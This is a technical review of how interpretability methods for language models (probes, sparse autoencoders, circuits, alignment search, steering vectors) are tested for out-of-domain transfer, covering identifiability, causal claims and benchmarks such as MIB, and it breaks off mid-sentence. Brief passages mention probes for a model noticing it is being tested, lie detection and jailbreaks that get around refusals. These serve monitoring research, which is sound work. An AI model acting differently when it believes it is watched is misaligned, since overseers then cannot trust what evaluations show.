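# Testing whether AI interpretability methods transfer: out-of-domain evaluation and benchmark design

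## What interpretability methods claim, and what it means for a result to transfer

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Its main subjects today are foundation models, which are large networks trained once on broad data, mostly text, and then used for many purposes. Developers choose how such a model learns but not what it learns, so researchers have built tools to find out. They use these tools to make claims about representation, such as that the model keeps track of whether a statement is true, and about computation, such as that the model solves a task by certain steps. They establish each claim on a particular set of inputs, and the claim transfers if it also holds on inputs of a different kind.

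The example throughout is a simple task. A model receives a short passage and a question, and the property of interest is whether the passage answers the question. "Singapore has reported 16 deaths" answers where the deaths occurred, but "showed the arrest of the prime suspect" does not answer where the arrest took place. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) includes both examples in its five datasets of answerable and unanswerable questions. Anyone who could detect this property inside a model could tell when its answer is a guess.

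### Activations and the tools that read them

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector per token through a stack of layers. The vector at a given layer and token position is an activation. Each layer adds to it: an attention module brings in information from other positions, and a small network called an MLP transforms what is already at the position. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the activation after layer $\ell$, with normalization steps left out, as

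$$h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell), \qquad h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}).$$

The model has processed both the passage and the question by the question's last token, so that token is a natural place to look for answerability.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations labelled for some property. A linear probe computes one score per input, $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $h$ is the activation, $w$ a learned direction, $b$ a learned offset and $\sigma$ a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Researchers usually evaluate the probe by its accuracy or AUROC (explained below) on held-out examples from the same dataset. A good result shows that the property can be decoded from the activation but, as Barez and colleagues stress, not that the model uses it.

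A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. An encoder $E$ turns the activation into a much longer vector $z = E(h)$ that consists mostly of zeros, and a decoder $D$ rebuilds the activation from it. In the standard version, training minimizes

$$\|h - D(z)\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1,$$

where the first term penalizes bad reconstruction and the second penalizes heavy use of the dictionary. The output is a short list of active features for each token. A person or another language model names a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. The usual grades are reconstruction error, the number of active features, and how much of the model's performance survives when the reconstruction replaces the real activation. None of these has anything to do with answerability in particular. To get a detector out of an SAE, Heindrich and colleagues search a dictionary of about 131,000 features for those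 that best separate answerable from unanswerable questions, and then fit only a scale and an offset to each.

Circuits concern computation. Here the output is a subgraph of the model: some attention heads and MLPs, and the connections between them. To find it, a researcher runs the model on a clean input and on a corrupted one (say, with the sentence that holds the answer swapped for another of equal length), copies the activation of one component from the corrupted run into the clean run, and measures how far the output moves. Components that barely move it drop out. The usual grade is faithfulness, for which a common measure replaces everything outside the circuit $C$ with corrupted activations and takes the share of performance that is left:

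$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,[\text{performance with only } C \text{ intact}]}{\mathbb{E}\,[\text{performance of the full model}]}.$$

Barez and colleagues call this ratio sufficiency and pair it with necessity, the share of performance the model loses when the researcher disables the circuit.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) starts from an algorithm that the researcher has already guessed. For answerability the guess might be that the model sets an internal variable, "the passage contains the answer", to yes or no, and then answers or declines accordingly. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, set out the procedure. Take a base input with an answerable question and a source input with an unanswerable one. Run both, and record the activations $r_{\text{base}}$ and $r_{\text{src}}$ at a chosen place. Then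 build a mixture

$$r_{\text{new}} = (I - Q^\top Q)\, r_{\text{base}} + Q^\top Q\, r_{\text{src}},$$

which keeps the base activation except in the subspace that the matrix $Q$ picks out, where it takes the source's values. Put $r_{\text{new}}$ into the base run and let the model finish. If the guess is right and $Q$ has found the variable, the model should now decline a question that it could have answered. Training adjusts $Q$ over many such pairs until the outputs match the guessed algorithm as often as possible. What comes out is a subspace, and its grade is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of pairs on which the model's output matches the prediction.

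A steering vector is the crudest of these tools and often takes the least compute. One common method is to subtract the model's average activation on one kind of input, such as answerable questions, from its average on another, such as unanswerable questions. Researchers then add a multiple of the resulting vector to the model's activations as it runs and measure how much more often the model declines to answer. They judge the vector by that change and by any side effects on other behaviour.

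### Measuring the loss

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a detector scores a random positive above a random negative. Suppose a probe gives three answerable questions, the positives, scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three unanswerable ones scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Of the nine possible pairs of an answerable and an unanswerable question, the answerable one scores higher in all but one (0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A tied pair would count as half. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect detector gives 1.

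AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can hide a failure. If the probe gave exactly half of each score above on a second dataset, the AUROC would still be 0.89. But a monitor that treats anything over 0.5 as answerable would call every question in that dataset unanswerable, and its accuracy would drop from four in six to three in six. Pooling the two datasets would also lower the AUROC to 0.82, because some answerable questions from the second dataset would score below unanswerable ones from the first. *Latent Undertow* (2026), a study of how typing errors affect probes, therefore reports accuracy at a fixed threshold, AUROC within each held-out dataset and AUROC over the pooled scores.

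Data are in-domain for a tool when they come from the same sources as the data the researcher used to fit or choose it. They are out-of-domain when they come from a source, format, topic or condition that played no part in either step. A researcher who trains probes at every layer on one dataset and then keeps the layer that does best on a second can no longer use the second as an out-of-domain test. *U-Space* (2026) avoids this by fitting each method on 256 labelled responses from one benchmark, choosing its settings and the layer it reads on another 256, and then testing it unchanged on every other benchmark.

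The transfer gap of a fitted tool is

$$\text{transfer gap} = S_{\text{in-domain}} - S_{\text{out-of-domain}},$$

with both scores on the same metric. A probe with an AUROC of 0.95 at home and 0.70 abroad has a gap of 0.25. (*U-Space* gives the same difference with the opposite sign, so that a loss appears as a negative number.) The gap means little without the two scores beside it, since a probe that is at chance everywhere has a gap of zero. It can also be large for reasons that have nothing to do with the tool. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) points out that a lower probe score on shifted data admits two explanations, a worse representation inside the model or data that carry less information about the target, and that raw scores cannot separate them.

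### Kinds of shift

Authors use "out-of-domain" for changes of very different sizes, and they disagree about which changes count. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026), for example, treats a second dataset of factual questions as the same domain with a different distribution, and reserves "out-of-domain" for changes such as moving from factual knowledge to mathematics. Both are out-of-domain under the wider definition above, although the move to mathematics is a much larger change. It is therefore safer to state what changed than to rely on the term alone.

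| Shift | Fitted on | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| New dataset for the same concept | Questions on encyclopedia paragraphs | Questions on one-sentence passages |
| New format or language | Passage first, question second, in English | Question first, or the same text in German |
| New type of the concept | Passages that leave out the fact asked for | Equations with a variable that has no given value |
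| Longer inputs | A paragraph | A fifty-page document |
| Another model | The base model | A version trained further to follow instructions |

The equations come from Heindrich and colleagues: given n = 17 and u = 38, the product of n and t has no answer.

Some of these changes keep the rule for the right answer the same. For example, Huang and colleagues use a task in which the model judges whether a price lies between two bounds, and they swap the dollar sign for a lira sign or add typing errors. Other changes affect which label goes with a given input. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, a 2022 review of how NLP researchers test generalization, calls it covariate shift when only the inputs change, label shift when only the label for a given input changes, and full shift when both change.

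Shifts also vary in size. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, keep the amount of training data constant but make it less like the test set in stages. They start with the test set's own training data, then use a mixture of other datasets, and finally use a single dataset for a different task. A change that looks like one shift may also be several. When *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) removes the numbering from a list of sentences, the input also gets shorter, which changes the position of every later token.

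Changing the model is a special case because the new model's activations must be in a form the probe can use. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) applies a base model's probe to versions of that model that developers produced by further training. For less closely related models, *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) first converts both models' activations to a common form.

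### What is supposed to transfer

"The answerability probe transfers" can mean that a fitted probe works unchanged. The researcher freezes the direction, the layer and the threshold, and runs the probe on new questions. A deployed monitor has to work this way, since nobody will have labels for future inputs. An intermediate version keeps the direction frozen but adjusts the threshold. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* recommends such recalibration on each new dataset. This is reasonable, but it requires labels from the new domain, so a result that depends on it should not be presented as one obtained without it.

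A weaker claim is that the procedure works again in a new domain. The researcher collects labels in that domain, trains a new probe on them and finds that it also does well. This supports the claim that answerability is linearly readable in both domains. It doesn't show that the old probe works in the new domain, because the new probe may point in a quite different direction.

When researchers rerun a procedure for finding circuits or other mechanisms, they also have to decide what would count as finding the same thing. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, notes that the numbering of attention heads within a layer is arbitrary, so "layer 3, head 1" in one model has no counterpart in another, even if both have the same design and training data. He proposes five respects in which mechanisms in two models might correspond: they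 do the same job, sit at a similar depth, appear at a similar point in training, connect to other components in the same way, or occupy a similar region of weight space. A claim that a circuit recurs in another model can be true in one respect and false in another, so whoever makes the claim has to specify which respect they mean.

Finally, a prediction may transfer. Suppose DAS has located the variable "the passage contains the answer", and the explanation is that the model's correct behaviour depends on it. On a new kind of input, one can then check whether the model still computes that variable and predict an error where it does not. Huang and colleagues make predictions of this sort. The explanation passes if the model errs where predicted, even though the mechanism has broken down on those inputs.

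### Why a transfer fails

Suppose a frozen answerability probe does well on its own dataset and poorly on another. This could have at least four causes, which need different remedies.

The probe may have learned a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data without being the property of interest. In one of the five answerability datasets, the unanswerable items pair a passage with a question from a similar item, so a probe could succeed by detecting a slight mismatch in topic. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) identifies a similar shortcut in probes meant to show whether a model registers that it is being tested. These probes conflate being evaluated with "looking like a benchmark". To prevent such shortcuts, the researcher has to vary the cue independently of the label in the training data.

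Or the model may hold a general representation that the researcher's selection method missed. An SAE dictionary may contain one feature for "this encyclopedia paragraph lacks the fact" and another for unanswerable questions in general. If the narrow feature separates the training examples slightly better, a search that keeps only the top-scoring feature will discard the one that transfers. Probes have the same problem, known as identifiability, because many directions can fit the training data about equally well.

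The model may also have no general representation to find. It might represent a missing fact along one direction and an undefined variable along another. Researchers can check this by refitting the probe on the new domain. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* does this across models, training a probe on the target model only as an after-the-fact diagnosis. If the refitted probe succeeds where the frozen one failed, the information is present but the old decision rule does not detect it. Stacey and colleagues interpret their own refits this way, writing that the relation between activations and the correctness of an answer appears to change from one distribution to the next. A failed frozen transfer therefore does not establish that the representation holds no recoverable information, as *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* cautions.

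Refitting alone can't separate this third cause from the other two, because a probe that had learned a shortcut would also improve when retrained. Training one probe on both domains together helps somewhat. If each domain has a direction that works well but no single direction works for both, separate representations become the more likely explanation. If a single direction does work for both, the representations may still be separate, because that direction could be the sum of two domain-specific directions that don't interfere with each other.

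Finally, the labels may no longer mean the same thing. One dataset from Heindrich and colleagues pairs a brief remark about a named person, "They really are a great actor", with a question about that person's age. The item is labelled answerable when the person is the actor Gerard Butler and unanswerable when it is an unknown Tania Scott, although neither passage gives an age. The label now records whether the model can be expected to know the person, which is worth studying but differs from the encyclopedia questions, where the label records whether the passage contains the answer. A perfect detector of whether the passage contains the answer would give both items the same low score and have an AUROC of 0.5. Retraining the probe on encyclopedia passages would not help, and the only way to discover the problem is to read the items.

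## Theory: why in-domain accuracy does not establish an interpretation

Researchers usually check an interpretation on held-out examples from the dataset in which they found it. This detects a probe that has memorized its training examples, but not one that relies on a shortcut, because the held-out examples contain the same shortcut. Tests of features, circuits and alignments have the same problem. If two explanations agree on every input of a certain kind, more inputs of that kind cannot show which one is right.

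### One neuron, several readings

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, illustrate this with machine translation. A model translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish as "El doctor perdió un estetoscopio". Spanish requires a gender that the English sentence doesn't give, and the model used the masculine. It may have done so because the sentence is about a doctor. Suppose researchers find a neuron whose activation makes the model write "el", and in their data this neuron is active whenever the sentence is about a doctor. If every doctor in the data is a man and every man is a doctor, the neuron is also active whenever the sentence is about a man, so the data can't show whether it responds to the profession or to the gender.

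If the neuron responds to doctors, the model is inferring gender from profession, and researchers can use the neuron to detect that bias. If it responds to men, it may only be passing on a gender stated in the sentence. The model could still be biased in that case, since an earlier layer might have inferred the gender from the profession.

Only inputs that separate the two properties can decide. "The doctor is the man", which Lee and colleagues use to illustrate the gender reading, is not such an input, because the person is still both. Female doctors and men in other jobs are. The researchers need both kinds, because "doctor" and "male" are not the only readings that fit the original data:

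| What the neuron responds to | Female doctor | Man in another job |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | Active | Inactive |
| Men | Inactive | Active |
| Male doctors only | Inactive | Inactive |
| Anyone who is a doctor or a man | Active | Active |

If researchers tested only female doctors and found the neuron inactive, they might conclude that it responds to men, but it could equally respond only to male doctors. Intervening on the neuron would not distinguish the four interpretations either, because under all of them, activating it makes the model write "el". They differ only in what activates the neuron in normal use.

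Real datasets contain similar coincidences. In natural language inference, a model judges whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. In several popular datasets, a model could often guess the answer from only one of the two sentences. Lee and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Srikanth and Rudinger, which found that models trained on both sentences do not necessarily rely on this cue. Finding a shortcut in the data therefore doesn't establish whether the model uses it, and the interpretation remains open.

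### Falsifiable, reproducible, predictive

Lee and colleagues want to use interpretability to evaluate models, and they set three criteria for its claims. A claim is falsifiable if some targeted test or intervention could show it to be wrong. Developers who use an interpretation to repair a known fault need falsifiability to tell whether they have found the cause. A result is reproducible if the method finds the same mechanism across runs and under small perturbations, which matters when the output looks fine and the only evidence of a fault is internal. A claim is predictive if it specifies what the model will do under untested conditions.

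The paper is slightly inconsistent about the role of out-of-domain tests. It first requires a reproducible interpretation to hold out of distribution, but later treats both readings of the neuron as reproducible and says that only their different out-of-domain predictions can decide between them. The later version is more useful because it separates repeating a result from testing a prediction that only one reading makes. Repeating the test on male doctors would not show which reading is right, because both predict the same result.

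Lee and colleagues then grade four families of methods:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

Developers train concept bottleneck models to predict a set of expert-chosen concepts first and to base the final answer on those. In one medical application, experts could improve such a model's final answer by correcting the concepts it had predicted from a knee X-ray. Because the concepts are explicit, claims about them are easy to refute, but a list drawn up for knees is of little use elsewhere. Attention maps, which show how strongly the model weights each earlier token, meet none of these criteria because they mostly redescribe what the model did.

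These grades are judgements rather than measurements, and the one for probes is generous. Refitting a probe on the same kind of data may well give the same result each time. But if reproducibility includes holding up on new distributions, the grade conflicts with Stacey and colleagues' finding that the relation between activations and correctness changes from one dataset to the next. The text better supports the low grade for SAEs. An SAE's features depend on its training data, and in one case a feature for refusing requests, found on chat-formatted text, did not carry over to ordinary web text.

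### What the evidence can identify

Statisticians have terms for the problem with the doctor neuron, and *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that interpretability researchers should adopt them. An estimand is the exact quantity that would answer the question if one could compute it. An equivalence class is a set of hypotheses that researchers cannot distinguish using the available interactions with the model. An estimand is identifiable up to such a class if it takes the same value for every hypothesis in the class and different values for different classes.

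In the example, the four rows of the table form one equivalence class, given data on male doctors and on women in other jobs. Every row gives the same activation for male doctors, which the data can confirm, but the rows give different activations for female doctors, and no amount of these data can show which is correct. A high in-domain score is therefore good evidence of how the neuron behaves on the kinds of input tested, and it is a mistake to present it as showing how the neuron behaves on other kinds.

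Whether two things can be told apart depends on which tests the researcher can run. Joshi and colleagues compare two iron filings, one magnetized and one not, that look and weigh the same but can be distinguished with a magnet. Similarly, a new type of input can split an equivalence class that years of work on the old type did not.

SAEs show how large the class can be. Take the training objective from the previous section without its sparsity term, and let $T$ be any invertible transformation of the feature vector. Replace the encoder $E$ by $T^{-1} \circ E$ and the decoder $D$ by $D \circ T$. The reconstruction is then

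$$D\big(T(T^{-1}(E(h)))\big) = D(E(h)),$$

exactly as before. Reconstruction error therefore cannot distinguish a dictionary with separate entries for speech and music from one in which every entry mixes the two. The sparsity penalty rules out many of these mixtures, but Joshi and colleagues point out that several different sparse dictionaries can reach similar values of the full objective. Nor do good verbal descriptions of the features settle the matter, since automatic scores for such descriptions can be high even on random networks.

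More varied data can shrink the class. An earlier method by Joshi and others, the sparse shift autoencoder, trains on pairs of texts that differ in unknown concepts. Under its assumptions, it provably recovers the concepts that vary, up to their order and scale. But if sentiment and topic always change together in the pairs, it provably cannot recover either one separately, which is the same problem as in the doctor example.

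Full identification is not always necessary. Joshi and colleagues propose that the requirement depend on the task:

- To classify inputs into two groups, it is enough to know the representation up to an affine transformation (a linear map plus a shift), because this preserves whether a flat boundary separates the groups.
- Steering requires that the subspace for the concept be separate from the others.
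- Editing a single piece of knowledge requires the individual components.

It is still an open question whether these requirements are sufficient in practice, as the proposal acknowledges. But it does explain how a probe can detect a concept well even though its direction is useless for editing. It also describes how probes can disagree without any of them being wrong. If a concept occupies a subspace of several dimensions, probes trained on different datasets may each find the direction that varies most in their own data. Each probe then captures only part of the representation and may transfer poorly, even though the model represents the concept in a general way.

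### The causal ladder

The type of evidence also limits the type of claim it can support. Joshi and colleagues use Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which has three rungs: association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on a higher one. The paper's running example is a model's refusal of harmful requests.

At the level of association, the researcher only observes. Let $y$ be whether the model refuses and $h$ its representation at some layer. If

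$$p(y \mid h) \neq p(y),$$

then refusal is decodable from that layer. It doesn't follow that the layer computes refusal, since an earlier layer might encode something else that influences both. Part-of-speech probes on BERT, an older language model, are a case in point. Joshi and colleagues recall that such probes exceeded 97% accuracy, yet when other researchers removed the information that the probes used, BERT's language modelling hardly changed.

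An intervention sets the representation to a chosen value $\tilde h$ and lets the rest of the network run. The researcher then compares the refusal rate under the intervention, $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde h))$, with the normal rate, $p(y)$. A difference shows that changing this representation changes refusal under the tested conditions. It doesn't show that this is the only mechanism for refusal, or that the same intervention would work against new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals). Many published steering and circuit results have failed to hold under new conditions.

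A counterfactual concerns one particular case. The model complied with a harmful prompt $x_0$, and the researcher asks which change of activation would have made it refuse:

$$y_{h \leftarrow \tilde h}(x_0) = \text{refusal}.$$

Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims about networks largely unverifiable, because the answer depends on what one holds fixed. Counterfactuals seem easier to test in a network than in medicine, since one can rerun the identical prompt with one activation changed but cannot treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. However, Joshi and colleagues leave open when patching an activation amounts to a true counterfactual.

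Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers to see how often claims go beyond their evidence. About half were worded in a way that could suggest a higher rung of the causal ladder than the method had reached. They assigned rungs partly by verb, so "encodes" could count as a counterfactual claim, though many researchers use the word more loosely. The figure is therefore better evidence of loose vocabulary than of wrong results, and the paper presents it that way.

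### Transportability

A claim's level on the ladder of causation does not determine how widely it holds. A successful counterfactual test supports a claim about one prompt, and a successful intervention supports a claim about the prompts on which the researcher tried it. Yet an association may hold across every available dataset. Transportability theory addresses when a causal effect established in one setting is valid in another, given what is known about how the settings differ.

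A made-up example shows the reasoning. A steering vector raises the refusal rate by 40 percentage points on short prompts and by 10 points on long ones. In the researcher's data 90% of prompts are short, so the average effect is 37 points. In deployment only 20% are short. If length is the only relevant difference between the settings, the effect there is a reweighted average,

$$\text{effect}_{\text{new}} = \sum_z \text{effect}(z)\, p_{\text{new}}(z) = 0.2 \times 40 + 0.8 \times 10 = 16,$$

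where $z$ is the length of the prompt. The average has fallen by more than half although nothing about the vector or the model has changed, and the researcher could have predicted the new figure.

The calculation works only if the researcher tested some long prompts and the effect at each length is the same in both settings. If the original data had no long prompts, the formula would contain an unknown term, much like the empty cells for female doctors. If the deployment prompts were also in a new language, the effect at each length might differ. Transportability theory makes such conditions explicit, but it can't supply the missing measurements. Joshi and colleagues say that interpretability researchers have largely not adopted these tools yet. They list as an open problem whether researchers can use the theory to predict which prompts an edit will affect before they edit the model.

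### An alignment for almost any algorithm

Methods built on interventions can also have the shortcut problem. DAS, for instance, accepts a hypothesized algorithm only if swapping part of the activations changes the output as the algorithm predicts. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show that this requirement rules out almost nothing if the method may look for variables in any form.

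DAS as described earlier looks for a variable in a linear subspace. The general version first passes the activations through an invertible function $\phi$, the alignment map, then swaps some coordinates of the result between two inputs, and finally applies $\phi^{-1}$ to return to ordinary activations. The theorem states that if five assumptions hold, then for any algorithm that solves the task there is a $\phi$ under which the network appears to implement that algorithm perfectly. The assumptions are:

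1. The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for finite strings of text.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables, with at least one to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

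The result covers swaps of values that actual inputs can produce, which are the ones that researchers use in practice.

Roughly, the proof works because the activations still contain all the information about the input (assumption 2). A sufficiently complicated $\phi$ can therefore compute any variable in the algorithm and store it in its own coordinate. After a swap, $\phi^{-1}$ has to return an activation that leads the network to the answer the algorithm would give, and assumption 3 ensures that one exists. The network then appears to implement the algorithm, even though $\phi$ does the computing.

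An existence proof doesn't show that training can find such a map, so Sutter and colleagues tested this. They compared three types of $\phi$. With the identity map, they looked for variables in individual neurons. The linear map was an orthogonal matrix, as in the original DAS, and the non-linear map was a reversible neural network whose size they could vary.

In their first task, a small network receives two pairs of vectors and must decide whether the vectors are equal in both pairs or in neither. One candidate algorithm computes the two equalities separately and then compares them. IIA was generally lowest with the identity map. The linear map did well in the early layers and much worse in the third, which would normally suggest that the variables are no longer accessible there. But the non-linear map reached near-optimal IIA in every layer. It also exceeded 80% on a network with random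 weights that had never learned the task. That network violates assumption 5 of the theorem, so the problem occurs in practice even outside the cases the theorem covers.

Another candidate algorithm, which copies the first vector and does everything else in one step, stayed at about 50% IIA with all three maps, roughly chance. The theorem guarantees that an alignment exists here, but training did not find it. The non-linear map fit 1,000 training examples almost perfectly, but with 1,280,000 it reached at most 55% even on the training set. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the map's limited capacity.

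The second task uses language models. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The candidate algorithm has one internal variable, whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA, and uses it to choose between the two names. Sutter and colleagues tested models from the Pythia family with 31 to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest learned the task. Yet a non-linear map could align the algorithm with all of them, and did so perfectly for models with random weights. For the largest model, an eight-layer map gave near-perfect IIA at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. The linear map's IIA followed the model's accuracy much more closely but was sometimes higher, so the linear map too may have learned part of the task.

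The IIA figures for the language task come from held-out sentences, but the same names appeared in the training and test sets. A map that has learned how a random network encodes "Juana" can use this in any sentence about her. Sutter and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on the largest model with different names in the two sets. Even the complex map failed on the random network, while the non-linear map remained perfect on the trained network and the linear map reasonably good. Changing the names distinguished the model that had learned the task from the one that had not, which the ordinary held-out set could not do.

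This single experiment on one model doesn't establish which algorithm the trained network implements. Other algorithms might also align with the network and still do so when the names change. The usual alternative is to restrict $\phi$ to linear maps, but this assumes that the model stores its variables linearly, which is part of what the researcher wants to find out. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose how complex the map should be. A transfer test at least rules out some maps without requiring that choice first.

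### Which shifts can decide

Changing the names was a small shift, but it was more informative than many larger ones would have been. A shift is useful if it breaks the shortcut while leaving the mechanism in place. With new names, the model still has to identify who is giving and who is receiving, but the map can't rely on names it could have memorized. Sentences about female doctors test the translation neuron in the same way, provided they are otherwise ordinary.

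A test's severity depends on whether the rival explanations predict different results, so distance from the training data is a poor measure of it. A larger shift may leave the shortcut intact. If a researcher tests the neuron on medical records instead of news, but all the doctors in the records are men, the readings still predict the same activations. A shift may also disrupt the mechanism itself. If the researcher feeds the model garbled text and the neuron stops firing, a defender of any reading in the table can blame the text.

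The model's own behaviour is a first check on whether the mechanism is still in place. If the model still gets the shifted inputs right and the interpretation fails, that is evidence against the interpretation but doesn't refute it, because the model may have reached the answer by another route. Joshi and colleagues note that several pathways in a network can produce the same behaviour. If the model also gets the inputs wrong, how to read the result depends on what the interpretation was meant to explain. An explanation of how the model succeeds may not apply to inputs on which it fails, unless the explanation predicted those errors.

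Test designers can break a shortcut on purpose only if they already suspect it. The table above has four rows because it covers only two properties, "doctor" and "male". A third property, such as the formality of the sentence, would add more readings and more cells to fill. Testing on many unrelated datasets is an easier way to break shortcuts that nobody has thought of, but a failure is then harder to explain.

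### Is success on proxy tasks enough?

"A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability", a December 2025 post by Neel Nanda and colleagues, takes a different approach and sets aside the question of what a representation really is. As Joshi and colleagues summarize it, researchers should choose proxy tasks on which success would mean progress towards an ultimate goal, and judge methods by how well they do on them. This is attractive because reconstruction error, sparsity and explanation scores are weak evidence that a method has found anything real, whereas the number of lies a method catches measures its performance on a practical task.

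Joshi and colleagues reply that this view assumes identifiability while trying to avoid it. They argue that success on a proxy is informative only if it depends on something that also matters beyond the proxy. Establishing this means ruling out internal explanations that would solve the proxy but fail on the goal, which requires identifiability. They cite probes built on SAE features that failed under distribution shift, and attribute the failure to training data that did not determine which features should generalize.

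The reply is right about the inference. If the translation neuron were used to detect sentences about doctors, it would score perfectly on the original data under all four readings, but it would keep working on new data under only one of them.

But the pragmatist can accept this and widen the proxy, adding female doctors and men in other jobs and keeping whichever detector still works. That requires no causal graph and no claim about what the model represents. Joshi and colleagues could answer that widening the proxy shrinks the equivalence class, and by their definition it does. But then identifiability only requires that the remaining explanations agree on the cases that matter, and a pragmatist has no reason to object to that. It doesn't imply the stronger conclusion that a method must recover the model's actual causal variables before anyone may rely on it.

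Disagreement remains about conditions that nobody can sample in advance, such as a future model or a new form of misuse. The proxy can't be widened enough to cover them, so the user needs another reason to expect the result to carry over. In causal theory, such a reason consists of a list of the differences between the settings and an argument that the effect does not depend on them. Nobody knows whether researchers can produce good arguments of this kind for large language models. Joshi and colleagues write that identifiability makes the failure of the SAE probes predictable, but they diagnosed it afterward, and they concede that prospective validation is still to come. A fair test would have them predict which datasets a given probe will fail on, then compare the accuracy of those predictions with that of a simple extrapolation from the probe's earlier scores.

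## Benchmarks with known answers: what the existing suites measure

Several teams have built test suites in which they can mark an interpretation right or wrong. Some train a network to run an algorithm they chose, so they know what it computes. Others leave the network unchanged and rely on knowing what it should output after a particular intervention. Still others, including most builders of lie-detector benchmarks, rely on labelled inputs. A high score means something different in each case, and only some of the suites also test transfer.

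### RAVEL and InterpBench

*RAVEL* (Huang et al., 2024) tests whether interpretability methods can separate the attributes of an entity. For example, a language model may know both which continent Paris is on and what language its people speak. The method has to find the part of the model's activation that holds only the continent. To check this, the researcher replaces that part with the corresponding part from a run on Tokyo. The model should now place Paris in Asia but still say that its people speak French. The score averages how often the target attribute changes and how often the others stay the same. Without the second requirement, a method could score well by selecting the whole activation.

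A version of DAS trained on both requirements did best. RAVEL also includes a modest test of transfer, scoring methods on entities and on sentence templates held out of training. However, its correct answers concern the model's behaviour. Nobody knows where Llama 2, the model in the main experiments, stores information about continents, or whether it stores it in one place.

*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) contains small transformers trained so that chosen components play the roles of the variables in a given algorithm and the remaining components do not affect the output. The circuit is therefore known, and a researcher can compare it, connection by connection, with the one that a method proposes. The usual score is an AUROC over connections, with those inside the known circuit as the positives. The test inputs come from the same task as the inputs used to find the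 circuit, so the suite measures recovery of the circuit, not transfer.

### MIB: circuits

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is the most ambitious attempt at a common standard. It covers four tasks and five models. Interpretability researchers had already studied two of the tasks at length: indirect object identification (IOI), the name-completion task that Sutter and colleagues also used, and arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits. Hardly anyone had studied the other two: multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object named in the prompt, and ARC, a set of grade-school science questions. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues chose these because they reasoned that work on the same few tasks can produce methods that are good only at those tasks.

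Four of the models are ordinary language models, ranging in size from GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters) to Llama 3.1 (8 billion). The fifth is an InterpBench-style model that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain a known circuit for IOI, according to the project's website.

In the circuit track, a method ranks the model's components or connections by importance, and the organizers build circuits of many sizes from the ranking. Let $m$ be how strongly the model prefers the correct answer to the answer that would be correct for a changed input, measured as a difference in logits (the scores from which the model computes its output probabilities). The faithfulness of a circuit $C$ in a model $N$ is

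$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m(\varnothing)$ is the preference left when activations from the changed input replace every component. Say the full model scores 4 and the fully replaced one −4. A circuit that scores 2 then has a faithfulness of 0.75. A circuit that leaves out a component working against the correct answer might score 6, which gives 1.25.

Researchers disagree about whether 1.25 is better than 1. Someone looking for the components that help with the task will say yes, but someone who wants to explain what the model does will say no, because the circuit outperforms the thing it is supposed to explain. MIB therefore has two scores, which add up faithfulness over circuits $C_k$ that contain a share $k$ of the model's connections:

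$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

A high circuit performance ratio (CPR) means the circuits do the task well, and a circuit-model distance (CMD) near zero means they behave like the whole model. Both metrics cover a range of circuit sizes, so a researcher cannot improve the result by reporting only the size at which the method looks good.

The best of the established methods were variants of attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of swapping each activation instead of performing every swap. Adding integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over several points between the original and the changed input, improved the estimates. Circuits made of connections also did better than circuits made of whole components.

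For the four ordinary models, though, nobody knows the true circuit, and a low CMD shows only that the proposed circuit behaves like the model on the test inputs. The planted circuit makes it possible to check how well behaviour tracks correctness. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report both kinds of score:

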